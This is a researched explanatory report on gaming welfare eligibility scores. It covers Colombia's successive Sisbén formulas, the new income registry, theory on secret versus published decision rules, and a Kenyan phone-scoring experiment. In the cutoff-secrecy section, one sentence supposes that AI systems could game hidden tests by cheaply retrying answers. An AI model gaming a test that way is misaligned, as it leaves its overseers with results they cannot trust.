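To estimate fairly how often people game scores, researchers would need to choose the programmes before anyone looked at their scores, and publish every result. They would also need records from governments that might not want to know the answer. Even then, they would have to check a sample of homes in each country to find the lies that density tests miss.

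## Did keeping the new formula secret stop the gaming in Colombia?

Colombia has replaced Sisbén's formula three times since local officials learned the original one, and each time it has kept the points secret. After the first change, scores no longer seemed to cluster at the cutoff, at least in Bogotá. But many households still gave answers that made them look poorer, and by the third version people were learning which answers worked even though they couldn't see the formula.

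The formula was only partly secret. The government hid how many points each answer carried, but families heard the questions and the cutoffs were public. Under Sisbén II, for example, a family in a town qualified for subsidised health insurance if it scored 22 points or fewer.

### Sisbén II: a secret formula and a national database

The government approved the second version in 2001, began interviewing in 2002 and put the new scores into use in 2005, according to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a planning document from CONPES, the national council for economic and social policy. Secrecy was one of several changes. The National Planning Department combined the separate databases that municipalities had kept under Sisbén I into a single national one. It also dropped reported income, which had caused problems, from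 the formula and added the official grade of the family's home and neighbourhood.

In *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012) studied the results in Bogotá, where interviewers recorded 3.9 million people between January 2003 and June 2005. The researchers had the formula but left it out of their article so that readers couldn't use it to qualify.

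Some of the old signs of manipulation were missing under the new formula. The scores the researchers recalculated almost always matched the recorded ones, and they found no strange cases like those in Sisbén I. Interviews did not surge before elections, but those surges had already ended after 1997, while the old formula was still in use. Bogotá had also suspended interviewing during the October 2003 elections to keep it from being used politically.

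The scores did not visibly bunch at the cutoff either. This is the best evidence that secrecy worked, though it isn't strong. Bottia and colleagues judged the bunching by eye from two charts and did not run a density test. They looked only at Bogotá and show no chart of its scores under Sisbén I, so we can't tell how much bunching there was to begin with.

### What 2,160 households told two interviewers

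The researchers also had a way to detect lies that leave no jump. In 2003, 12,771 Bogotá households had answered a quality-of-life survey that did not affect anyone's benefits. The researchers looked for the same addresses in the Sisbén database and checked that household size and the age and sex of the head and spouse matched. This gave them 2,160 households that had answered similar questions twice, once with something to gain and once without. They applied the formula to both sets of answers and compared the resulting levels, which range from 1 for the poorest to 6.

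Of these households, 351 had subsidised health insurance. Their Sisbén answers put 21 percent of them in a lower level than their survey answers did, and 4 percent in a higher one. Honest mistakes should lower a household's level about as often as they raise it, so Bottia and colleagues subtracted the 4 percent from the 21 percent and attributed the remaining 17 percent to deliberate misreporting. The same subtraction gives about 7 percent for the 1,809 households without the insurance.

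Their figures don't support their conclusion that nearly a fifth of the people with subsidised insurance got in by misreporting. Levels 1 and 2 both qualified, and about 50 of the 70 or so households that Sisbén placed lower had only gone from level 2 to level 1, which could reduce their hospital charges but didn't affect their eligibility. About 18 households had moved from level 3 into the eligible range and 6 had moved out of it, a net gain of 12, or about 3 percent of the 351. (These counts are approximate because the published table contains small arithmetical errors.) Most of the 351 had probably qualified on their old scores, since the new ones did not come into use until 2005. The 17 percent is better read as a measure of how often families understated what they had.

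The article also gives a figure of 10 percent for the old formula, which comes from the same interviews as the 17 percent for the secret one. The researchers put the same two sets of answers through the old formula, which placed 31 percent of the insured households lower and 21 percent higher. The two figures differ only because the formulas weight the answers and divide the levels differently, so they don't show that gaming rose once the formula was secret. To measure gaming under Sisbén I, the researchers would have needed the answers people gave in the 1990s.

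The separate items show what people understated. The table counts the people in matched households whose two interviews disagreed, out of 8,446.

| Item | Survey says yes, Sisbén says no | Sisbén says yes, survey says no |
|---|---|---|
| Cable or satellite television | 1,345 | 538 |
| Oven | 1,282 | 1,062 |
| Refrigerator | 942 | 522 |
| Toilet inside the home | 883 | 93 |
| Washing machine | 855 | 590 |
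| Good-quality floor | 815 | 732 |
| Colour television | 787 | 280 |

Many of the disagreements must be errors, because hundreds of people appeared to own things in the Sisbén interview that they lacked in the survey. The two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel out for ovens and floors, but clearly not for toilets and televisions. An interviewer who enters the home can see the toilet and the refrigerator, so Bottia and colleagues suspect that some interviewers colluded. A family that shares a bathroom with other tenants might honestly answer either way about the toilet, but that would not explain why the answers changed mostly in one direction.

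The matched households were not a random sample. The method left out everyone who had moved, and the matched and unmatched groups differed significantly on 85 percent of the characteristics the researchers compared. Some Sisbén interviews also took place up to two years after the survey, so a family's circumstances could have changed in between. The delay probably matters less, because the scores from the two sources agreed equally well for early and late interviews. Families also tend to acquire appliances over time, which would hide misreporting rather than look like it.

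Bottia and colleagues found that better-off households understated their scores more, so they call the misreporting regressive. Some of this pattern would appear even if nobody lied, because a household that happened to look richer in the survey than it really was will tend to look poorer in any second interview.

### The answer that people could guess

The planning department soon found people using a simpler trick in its new national database. Colombia grades homes from stratum 1, the poorest, to stratum 6, based on the outside of the building and its surroundings. These grades decide who gets cheaper utilities, and the new formula also counted them. People asked for their interview form to show a lower stratum, and CONPES admits there were no controls to stop them.

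They could see that this would help without knowing the formula. Bottia and colleagues used the quality-of-life survey to estimate how Bogotá's population would fall into the levels under each formula. We can use these estimates to work out what share of people in each stratum would be in levels 1 and 2, and so qualify.

| Stratum | People in Bogotá | Eligible under Sisbén I formula | Eligible under Sisbén II formula |
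|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476,000 | 41% | 98% |
| 2 | 2,448,000 | 20% | 89% |
| 3 | 2,938,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 592,000 | 0.3% | 0% |

Under the secret formula, nearly everyone in stratum 2 qualified and almost nobody in stratum 3 did. A difference this sharp is hard to explain unless the stratum carried a lot of points. Anyone who compared results with friends in a poorer neighbourhood could have worked out that the stratum mattered. The old formula, which officials had seen, was harder to guess from the results.

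This also weakens the evidence from the missing bunching, because a person who lowers one heavily weighted answer may land well below the cutoff.

The same figures cast doubt on one claimed success of Sisbén II. Bottia and colleagues report that over 75 percent of people with subsidised insurance in Bogotá were in the two eligible levels of the new score, compared with less than 40 percent nationally under the old score. But the new formula put about 39 percent of Bogotá's population in those levels, while the old one put only 12 percent there. Because the eligible group was about three times as large, a larger share of recipients would have fallen into it even if the city had selected people no better than before.

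### Sisbén III: learning from provisional scores

The planning department removed the stratum from the third version, which came into use in November 2011. The points stayed secret. CONPES published a chart of all 27 weights, but with labels such as "Vivienda 1" (housing 1) in place of the variable names. Each programme now set its own cutoff, and a score below 30 was low enough for nearly all of them.

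In the years up to December 2015, the number of people scoring below 30 grew by 13 percent a year, while the whole database grew by 4.4 percent a year. The number scoring between 30 and 50 shrank by 1.7 percent a year. Yet poverty fell over the same period, whether the government measured it by income or by living conditions.

One answer, the fourth category of dwelling, looked especially suspicious. It described no more than 7 percent of homes in national surveys, but accounted for 24 percent of Sisbén records in the 14 main cities, 32 percent in other towns and 43 percent in the countryside. The database covered poorer people more fully, but it held roughly three-quarters of the population. Even if every household in that category had registered, its share should not have been much above 10 percent.

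CONPES does not name the category, but it may be a single room, because one of its examples is a family that said it had moved from a house to a room. Nothing else in the family's record changed, and its score fell from 12 to 5.1. Another family's score fell from 13.7 to 1.9 because the household increased in size and a member who had been to secondary school was later recorded with only primary schooling.

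People could discover these effects because municipalities could calculate a provisional score before the planning department published the official one. CONPES reports that both local staff and citizens used this to find out which changes lowered a score. The rules also set no limit on how many interviews a dissatisfied person could request. Keeping the formula secret therefore gave little protection against local staff, who had been the main worry after Sisbén I.

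Sisbén III had other problems besides manipulation. CONPES blames part of the problem on the formula's outdated weights, which came from the 2005 census. When CONPES applied the formula to surveys that had no effect on benefits, the share of people scoring below 50 who were not poor by income rose from 46.8 percent at the start of the decade to 49.9 percent in 2015. Lying in Sisbén interviews can't explain this rise, because the survey answers didn't come from those interviews.

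But old weights are a poor explanation for the rapid growth in low scores. If the weights stay the same while homes and schooling improve, honest scores should go up. A better innocent explanation is that people updated their records selectively. Three-quarters of the people in the database still had information from 2009–11. Families who had become poorer had a reason to ask for a new interview, and those who had become richer had a reason not to. Bottia and colleagues describe the same drift under Sisbén I. Selective updating could make the database look poorer each year even if every answer were true, but it would not explain why 43 percent of rural records listed the same unusual type of dwelling.

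### Sisbén IV: estimated income and cross-checks

The plan for the fourth version, which CONPES approved in December 2016, dealt with provisional scores. Municipalities would no longer hold databases they could edit or use to calculate scores. They would send each change to the planning department, which would check it against other records and publish the result within six days. The plan also called for random unannounced visits, limits on repeated interviews, and the removal of people whose answers were clearly false, unless they could show otherwise. Officials who entered false data could lose their jobs and face prosecution.

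The new formula estimates each household's income per person from traits such as its housing, possessions and work. The planning department publishes the equation but not the weights. It fits the weights to a continuous household survey, so it can update them without waiting for another census. It also planned separate weights for Bogotá and for the urban and rural parts of each of Colombia's departments, so an answer that helps in one place may help less in another.

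Households now see a group instead of a score out of 100. The groups are A (extreme poverty), B (moderate poverty), C (vulnerable) and D (not poor), as the newspaper El Cronista explains, and each has numbered subgroups. This gives people less feedback, because a changed answer has no visible effect unless it moves them into another subgroup.

Colombia also began checking answers against 34 public and private databases, according to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation. These checks can reveal a new formal job without another interview. They are much less useful for casual earnings or answers about the home.

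Nobody seems to have repeated the Bogotá comparison for Sisbén IV, so we don't know whether people misreport less than before. Recent criticism of Sisbén IV has mostly been about people it wrongly leaves out. In April 2026 Prosperidad Social, the agency that runs the main cash transfers, proposed a reform partly because people were losing benefits after occasional earnings, El Cronista reported. Amnistía Internacional's *Colombia* (2026) examines how Sisbén keeps people from social protection. Rodríguez Rincón (2026), in *Sisbén*, describes Amnistía's concern that two programmes, a pension for poor older people and a family cash transfer, fail to reach many who could receive them. Stricter checks may have reduced gaming while making these exclusions worse, but we have no good measure of either effect.

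### The Universal Income Registry

Colombia is now trying to replace Sisbén with the Universal Income Registry, which a 2023 law created. The rules are in the Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 875 de 2024* (2024). The registry is meant to classify everyone with a valid identity document, including the rich, using three kinds of information in order of preference:

- Income that already appears in official records, such as social security contributions and tax payments.
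- Other official records about the household, where there is no record of its income.
- The household's own declaration, where the records are missing. Households must renew it at least once a year and make it under oath, and each adult has to declare their own earnings.

This makes lying harder for people with formal jobs. For everyone else, the planning department still has to estimate income from other traits, so many informal workers will in effect face another proxy-means test.

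The change has not gone to plan. The decree required programmes to use the registry from the second quarter of 2026 and repealed the Sisbén rules from 1 July. García Blandón's *¿Adiós al Sisbén?* (2026) reported that in June the government was instead planning to replace Sisbén gradually over two years. The transition began in Bogotá on 1 July with data from 47 public bodies, according to Trujillo Velásquez's *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén* (2026). Pulzo's *Atención beneficiarios del Sisbén* (2026) reported that about a week later the government postponed the registry's start to 1 August.

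Then households began to see their new classifications. Yepes Vidal (2026) reports in *Más de 119.000 hogares de Antioquia tienen nueva clasificación del Sisbén* that more than 119,000 households in the department of Antioquia had a different classification by September, and that an adjustment period lasts until July 2027. The government had just postponed Sisbén's exit after thousands of complaints, according to *¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?* (Rios, 2026).

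Reports since then conflict. Narvaez Eraso (2026), in *Presidente Abelardo De la Espriella fortalece y conserva el Sisbén en Colombia*, described the delay as the new president's decision to keep Sisbén and called the registry a failure. Three weeks later, Ojeda (2026), in *Sisbén*, reported that the move to the registry was continuing. Both could be partly right if Sisbén stays in use during the adjustment period. It's too early to say whether the registry reduces gaming.

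### What secrecy costs the people being scored

Fundación Karisma (2025) points out that the planning department designs Sisbén, runs it and controls its database, and that the law keeps the classification algorithm confidential. A family can still challenge some mistakes without knowing the formula, such as a record that shows five years of schooling instead of three. But if the answers are right and the formula's weights are bad, the family has no way of finding out.

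In an example from CONPES, a crowded family of four with 260,000 pesos a month per person got the same Sisbén III score as a couple with 570,000 pesos each and plenty of room. The formula did not include income. The family could not have told from its own score that the formula was unfair to it, and without the weights it could hardly have argued its case. The planning department found the problem because it could compare many households and knew the formula.

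In ruling T-067 of 2025, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that algorithmic transparency is an essential part of the right to public information, according to *Principio de Transparencia Algorítmica en el sector público* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The ombudsman and the inspector general then issued a directive on how public bodies should apply the principle. The ruling was not about Sisbén and does not itself make the formula public, but the government will now find it harder to treat the formula as confidential without giving reasons.

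According to Privacy International, a UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty made a different demand after visiting Colombia, that the government not let a classification exclude people automatically. This would help people whom the formula misjudges, even if the weights stayed secret, because an official would have to consider their circumstances. It would also give local officials back some of the discretion they abused under Sisbén I.

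Secrecy can also make the data worse. In focus groups for the review of Sisbén III, people said they avoided updating their records because they believed that getting a job or buying household goods would raise their score and make them lose their benefits. People who can't tell which changes matter have reason to report none of them. Publishing the weights would not remove this fear, since some improvements do raise the score. CONPES proposed that each programme should tell people how long their benefits would last even if their score rose, which a government can do without revealing the weights.

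### Which gaming did secrecy reduce?

Secrecy most plausibly affected officials who had been placing scores just under the cutoff. Under Sisbén I, they could look up the points, and without the list they would have found it harder to make the smallest change that got someone in. The smooth charts from Bogotá fit this explanation, but they also fit others, because Sisbén II brought national supervision and a new set of questions too. A clerk who knew that the planning department would see the records might have stopped even if he still had the list.

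Secrecy did much less to stop households from understating their wealth. They could guess that a television or a higher stratum would count against them, and the Bogotá comparison suggests that many acted on such guesses. It also didn't stop people from learning by trial and error under Sisbén III. Taking provisional scores away from the municipalities probably did more to prevent that than hiding the weights had, though the government introduced new penalties and cross-checks in the same reform.

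The planning department could test this with data it should already have. It planned to centralise the database gradually between 2017 and 2019. If municipalities lost their provisional scores at different times, the department could check whether the suspicious dwelling category became less common soon after each loss, but not in places that still had the scores.

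## Is it better to hide a rule or to publish one built to resist gaming?

Colombia hid the points behind its poverty score, but people still guessed which answers would help them. A government can instead publish its rule and design it so that gaming does less harm. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) compared these approaches in Kenya. Publishing an ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent. A published rule designed to resist gaming had only 9 percent more error than the ordinary rule had when kept secret. The secret rule was therefore the most accurate, at least for a few weeks and with small sums at stake. Whether it would remain so depends on how easily people can change their answers and how soon they work out the rule.

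### When does hiding a cutoff work?

Suppose households with 50 points or fewer qualify for a benefit worth 60 to each household. Lowering its score puts a burden of 10 per point on a household, in trouble, risk or discomfort at lying, and a household does it if the benefit at least equals the total burden. If everyone knows the cutoff, only households with 51 to 56 points have a reason to lower their scores, and they lower them to 50.

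Now suppose households know only that the cutoff lies between 40 and 60, and think every position equally likely. Each point a household takes off its score raises its chance of qualifying by 1/20. Since qualifying is worth 60, that gain is worth 3. Taking off a point still costs 10, so no household does it.

If lowering a score by one point costs only 2, secrecy works much less well. Each point is worth more than it costs, so every household in the range lowers its score to 40, where it is sure to qualify. Households with up to 70 points do the same, because getting from 70 to 40 costs exactly 60. If households knew the cutoff, those with up to 80 points would get in, so secrecy still keeps out those with 71 to 80. But it also leads households with 41 to 50 points to give false answers, when they would have qualified with honest ones.

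In general, hiding the cutoff stops gaming if

cost per point > value of the benefit / width of the range

Secrecy therefore works only when gaming costs people more than they expect to gain, and the expected gain depends on the size of the benefit and how much they know about the rule. If the benefit were worth 240, each point would bring 12, and even households that pay 10 a point would game their answers. The same would happen with the original benefit if people compared results with their neighbours and narrowed the range to five points. The same condition applies to hidden tests for AI systems, and an AI system may be able to try another answer with almost no effort.

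Hiding a score's weights can do even less to prevent gaming than hiding its cutoff. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight consider a payment that rises steadily with the score. If people don't mind risk and their guesses about the weights are right on average, they change their behaviour as much, on average, as they would if they knew the weights. Uncertainty holds back only people who dislike risk or whose guesses are wrong on average.

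### Setting a published rule to allow for gaming

Strategic classification is the theory of decision rules for people who change their behavior in response to them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to admit children who will do well. The number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a child will do, but if the school uses that number to decide admissions, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

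Their model is a game with two players. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant, who has traits x and knows the rule, then moves to whichever traits y give the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c is the cost of the change. Getting accepted instead of rejected is worth 2, so Contestant moves only if the cost is below 2. Jury wants the final decision to be correct for the traits Contestant started with. Because Jury moves first and can predict the response, it can choose a rule that gives good decisions after everyone has gamed it.

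When the benefit is worth 60 and lowering a score costs 10 per point, a rule built to resist gaming is easy to find. The government wants to pay households whose honest score is 50 or less, so it publishes a cutoff of 44. Households with honest scores of 45 to 50 lower their scores to 44. A household at 51 would have to spend 70 to get a benefit worth 60, so it stays out. The government pays exactly the households it meant to pay, although many of their scores are false.

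Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can get as close as it likes to the best possible accuracy, with a fast algorithm and enough examples, if costs have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Books fit this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs only the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast method can always find even a locally best rule, meaning one that no small change would improve, unless two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different are the same. These results concern the worst cases, which a designer choosing one cutoff on one score doesn't face.

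Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing the link to a malicious site would defeat its purpose. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates of how hard each feature was to change were poor. But they simulated the spammers' responses, so the test could not show whether real spammers would behave that way.

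### Who pays for a stricter cutoff?

The cutoff of 44 gives correct decisions only because eligible families lie. An honest family with 48 points gets nothing. A family with 50 points has to spend 60 on gaming to get a benefit worth 60, so it gains nothing either. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2019) calls this extra cost to qualified people the social burden of a rule, and shows that designers trade it off against accuracy.

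The burden is worst where gaming is easiest. At 2 per point, the government would have to publish a cutoff of 20, and every household with 21 to 50 points would have to give false answers to get the benefit intended for it. A welfare ministry could hardly defend a rule that makes some poor families lie to qualify, even if a school might defend a standard that students have to work to meet.

The example also assumes that everyone pays the same price per point. Suppose families with a friend in the town hall pay 5 instead of 10. With a cutoff of 44, they can get in even if they start with as many as 56 points. To keep out everyone above 50, the government would have to publish a cutoff of 38, but that would exclude families without a friend who have 45 to 50 points. Any cutoff between 38 and 44 would produce some of both errors.

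Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) find this pattern more generally in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. When one group can game a rule more easily than another, the best rule for the decision-maker wrongly accepts some of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some of the disadvantaged group. They also show that, in some cases, a subsidy meant to help the disadvantaged group with its costs makes the decisions more accurate but leaves both groups worse off.

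### What happens if the stricter rule is secret?

A cautious government might set its cutoff at 44 to allow for gaming and then keep it secret as well. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show how this can backfire. They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the error rate when people respond to f̂, their estimate of the rule, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real rule f. If the difference is positive, publishing the rule would give better decisions.

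Suppose the real cutoff is 44 but households believe it is 46. Those with 45 or 46 points think they already qualify, so they do nothing and fail. Those with 47 to 50 points lower their scores to 46 and also fail. Households are wrong about only two scores, 45 and 46, yet the government rejects eligible households at all six scores from 45 to 50. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes this way the enlargement set. They prove that everyone in it would have passed under the published rule and fails under the secret one.

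The price of opacity can also be negative. If the government had set its cutoff at 50 without allowing for gaming, publishing it would let in households with 51 to 56 points, and secrecy might keep them out. Ghalme and colleagues accept that an ordinary secret rule can sometimes beat the best published one. Their result is mainly a warning against hiding a rule designed on the assumption that people will game it correctly. A designer who knew what people believed about the rule could adjust for it, but a government that hides its formula seldom knows what they believe.

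Some people are also likely to be more mistaken about a hidden rule than others. In Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with loan data, applicants learned about the rule from people they knew, and secrecy disproportionately harmed those with few connections. People can also pool what they know, as in Germany, where volunteers collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret credit score of a company called SCHUFA.

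A government could disclose part of the rule, but theory gives no simple method for choosing which part. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models a designer who announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Finding the best set to announce is NP-hard if people can start with any beliefs about the rule.

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives a different argument for secrecy. An employer wants two tasks done, and the worker knows which is easier for him. If he also knows how much each task counts towards his pay, he can concentrate on whichever pays best for the effort. If he doesn't know, and dislikes risk, he spreads his effort over both. The employer gets more balanced work, but the worker bears more risk for the same total effort. The argument is a good reason to keep exam questions secret, because the examiner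 wants students to study the whole subject. It is less useful for a poverty score, because the government doesn't want applicants to put effort into any of the answers.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), two legal scholars, argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that disclosure makes gaming possible in fewer situations than officials claim. People can game a trait only if they can change it without changing what it stands for. Publishing the weight on the age of the head of household gives a family little opportunity to game the score, because identity papers can confirm age, while publishing the weight on livestock gives it more. This is a reason to decide trait by trait what to disclose, instead of keeping the whole formula secret.

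### Giving less weight to what people can change

Moving the cutoff corrects for gaming when everyone games to the same extent. If every household takes three points off its score, the government can lower the cutoff by three and pay the same people. If some households take off six points and others none, a low score may come from poverty or from skill at gaming, and no cutoff can separate the two. Frankel and Kartik call such information muddled. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, they show that a designer should then rely less on the data.

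A small example shows why. Suppose the right payment for each person depends on need, and one trait measures need perfectly while nobody games it. Need has a variance of 1. Once the payment depends on the trait with weight β, each person shifts the trait by β times their own ability to game, which also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to need. After correcting for the average shift, the average squared error of the payments is

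(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first part comes from using too little of a good measure, and the second from the noise that gaming adds.

| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trait | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits it to data from before anyone games | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits it to gamed data until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Allows for gaming in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

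Using the trait at full weight is no better than ignoring it. Refitting recovers most of the loss but leaves the weight too high, because each new estimate treats the current amount of gaming as fixed. A designer who sets the weight lower also reduces the gaming. The lower weight is hard to stick to, because at 0.59 the answers are more reliable than before and the designer is tempted to use them more.

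Gaming can add information rather than noise when the people who find it easiest to change a trait are also the ones the programme wants to reach. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's method can then put more weight on that trait.

People can also respond to some rules by really improving. A student can raise a mark by studying or by copying, and the examiner sees only the mark. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan ask which rules lead people to choose the effort the designer wants. They find that if any rule that never penalises better results can do this, a simple weighted sum can too. Their approach suits exams better than poverty scores, because a proxy-means test counts real improvements in a family's life, such as an indoor tap or more schooling, against it.

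### The Kenyan experiment

All these designs depend on knowing how hard it is for people to change each trait. Theorists assume the answer, but Björkegren and colleagues measured it. They built a smartphone app called Smart Sensing with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and 1,557 Kenyans took part. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as when people made calls, which apps they opened and how full they kept the battery.

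The app imitated lenders that decide on small loans by analysing phone use. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time, and borrowers already had reasons to game the lenders' scores. According to a Bloomberg report that the researchers cite, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people directly. A typical message offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as high earners based on their phone use.

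In the first stage, the researchers measured how readily people changed each behaviour. Participants had no reason to change anything in some weeks, while in others the app offered each person a randomly chosen rate for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings per incoming call, up to a limit of 250. Some people instead lost money for each action. The model assumes that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², so someone paid β per unit changes it by β/c. The model roughly fitted the data, though people reacted less to losses than to rewards.

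| Behaviour in a week | Estimated c | Extra units if paid 1 cent for each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Sending more texts is easy, while getting more people to text you requires their cooperation. People also differed in gaming ability, and someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. These differences make the data harder to interpret, and they were largest for the behaviours that were easiest to change.

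### An ordinary rule and a robust one

The researchers then built two rules for each characteristic they wanted to predict. They fitted the ordinary rule with LASSO, a standard form of regression that drops weak predictors, using data from weeks when nobody had a reason to game. For the robust rule, they chose the weights that would give the smallest error after everyone had responded to the rule. They limited each rule to three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen. The rules for income looked like this.

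| | Ordinary rule (cents) | Robust rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 301 | 305 |
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

The robust rule puts much less weight on sending texts, the easiest behaviour to change, but keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change.

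In the final weeks, participants received offers based on these rules, and the researchers randomly varied whether the rule was secret or published. Participants always knew what the app was meant to predict, but only a published rule came with its weights and a calculator that showed what they would earn from different numbers of calls and texts. After seeing a published rule for income, a participant never received a secret one for income.

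The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid and what each person's real characteristics called for. It pools eight characteristics, including income, marital status and performance on a reasoning test. (The measure is the root mean squared error, in which large gaps count more.)

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

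Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error from $3.78 to $4.64, or 23 percent. Publishing the robust rule instead gives an error 9.3 percent above $3.78, which is a 59 percent smaller increase. The true increase for the robust rule could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. An earlier version of the paper estimated it at about 8 percent.

Among published rules, those built to resist gaming had 11 percent lower error than ordinary ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5 percent and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

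### Why did secrecy do so well in Kenya?

Participants were bad at guessing what the secret rules rewarded. Across all the rules, only 39 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that paid more when the rules were secret, compared with 75 percent when they were disclosed. Families in Bogotá could guess that owning a television would count against them, but it is much harder to guess that high earners in Nairobi send fewer texts.

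Participants also had little time to learn, because the final stage lasted about two months and the characteristics changed during it. A lender or a ministry may use one formula for years. If a secret rule became fully known, its error would presumably rise towards the error measured when the rule was published, which was $4.64 for the ordinary rule and $4.13 for the robust one. The robust rule therefore offers some protection against a leak, and in Kenya it was no less accurate than the ordinary rule while both were secret.

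The Kenyan result is more encouraging than Ghalme and colleagues' warning about secret robust rules, probably because the rules were designed differently. A cutoff of 44 works only if eligible people game it, so it fails badly if they guess wrong. The Kenyan rules mostly reduced the weight on texts, which does little harm if nobody responds. The most accurate option in Kenya was a robust rule kept secret. Publishing the robust rule raised its error from $3.71 to $4.13, or 11 percent, and a government would have to decide whether people's ability to understand and challenge their scores justifies the larger error.

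### How far can we trust the Kenyan numbers?

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in their online appendix that they chose the characteristics partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed enough. They acknowledge that this favours cases where gaming matters more than usual. The robust rule would probably gain less for a randomly chosen characteristic.

The phone data also predicted some of the characteristics very weakly. Ten behaviours together explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in income, and paying everybody the same average amount would have raised the error for income by little more than 1 percent. So the income rules had very little accuracy to lose. A proxy-means test that predicts consumption much better could lose more.

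One check casts doubt on whether publishing a rule makes its decisions less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the comparison without people they had earlier paid to change a behaviour that appeared in the rule. The errors of the published rules hardly changed, at $4.68 for the ordinary kind and $4.11 for the robust kind. But the errors of the secret rules rose to $5.12 and $4.41, which would mean that disclosure made the decisions more accurate. The $5.12 is imprecise, and it is hard to see why leaving out about 14 percent of the observations should change the result so much. Robust rules still had smaller errors than ordinary ones in this check, but it did not reproduce the 23 and 9.3 percent figures.

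The model was also better for choosing rules than for predicting how much people would game them. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published ordinary rules, far above the actual $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Some robust rules contained small estimation mistakes, but the typical one should still have achieved about 90 percent of the available improvement.

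Nobody has run a similar experiment with a welfare score. Two differences probably matter most. Participants in Kenya could earn at most about $10 a week for a short time, whereas a poor family may gain a large part of its income for years, so it would have more reason to game a published formula. Participants also had to change how they used their phones, while a welfare applicant can often just give a false answer.

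A ministry could still get a rough idea of these costs without an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different uses of their phones. The costs implied by these predictions correlated only loosely with the measured ones (0.30). Even so, a rule for income based on the predictions achieved about 80 percent of the simulated improvement that the measured costs gave. For the reasoning test, the predictions made almost no difference.

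### Sloping the benefit

A government can also change what people gain from gaming. Suppose that instead of paying 60 to everyone with 50 points or fewer, it reduces the payment gradually from 60 at 40 points to nothing at 60. Each point a household takes off in that range now brings it 3, the same as the expected gain when the cutoff was hidden somewhere in the range. If taking off a point costs a household 10, nobody games and the government doesn't need to keep the rule secret, but if it costs 2, every household between 40 and 60 points still misreports its answers.

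The slope has other drawbacks. Households with 41 to 50 points get less than they did before, and some of the money goes to households with 51 to 59 points. If the score depends on earnings, people across a wider range of incomes lose some benefit whenever they earn more, which may discourage work.

A sharp eligibility cutoff can be worth having even if it leads some people to give false answers. In *Welfare Analysis of Changing Notches*, Bergstrom, Dodds and Rios (2022) studied what happened in June 2014 when Brazil raised the income limit for Bolsa Família's basic payment from 70 to 77 reais per person a month, and the payment itself from 70 to 77 reais per household. About 49,000 more households then reported incomes at the new limit. Roughly 27,000 of them had previously reported incomes at the old limit, so about 22,000 had lowered their reported incomes.

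Bergstrom and colleagues estimate that each real the government spent on this change was worth between 0.90 and 1.12 reais to the households affected. They argue the change was probably worthwhile because recipients are very poor and even the people who misreport are typically in the poorer half of the population. The estimate applies only to this small adjustment and does not show whether reducing benefits gradually would have been better than a sharp cutoff.

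### Choosing traits that are hard to fake

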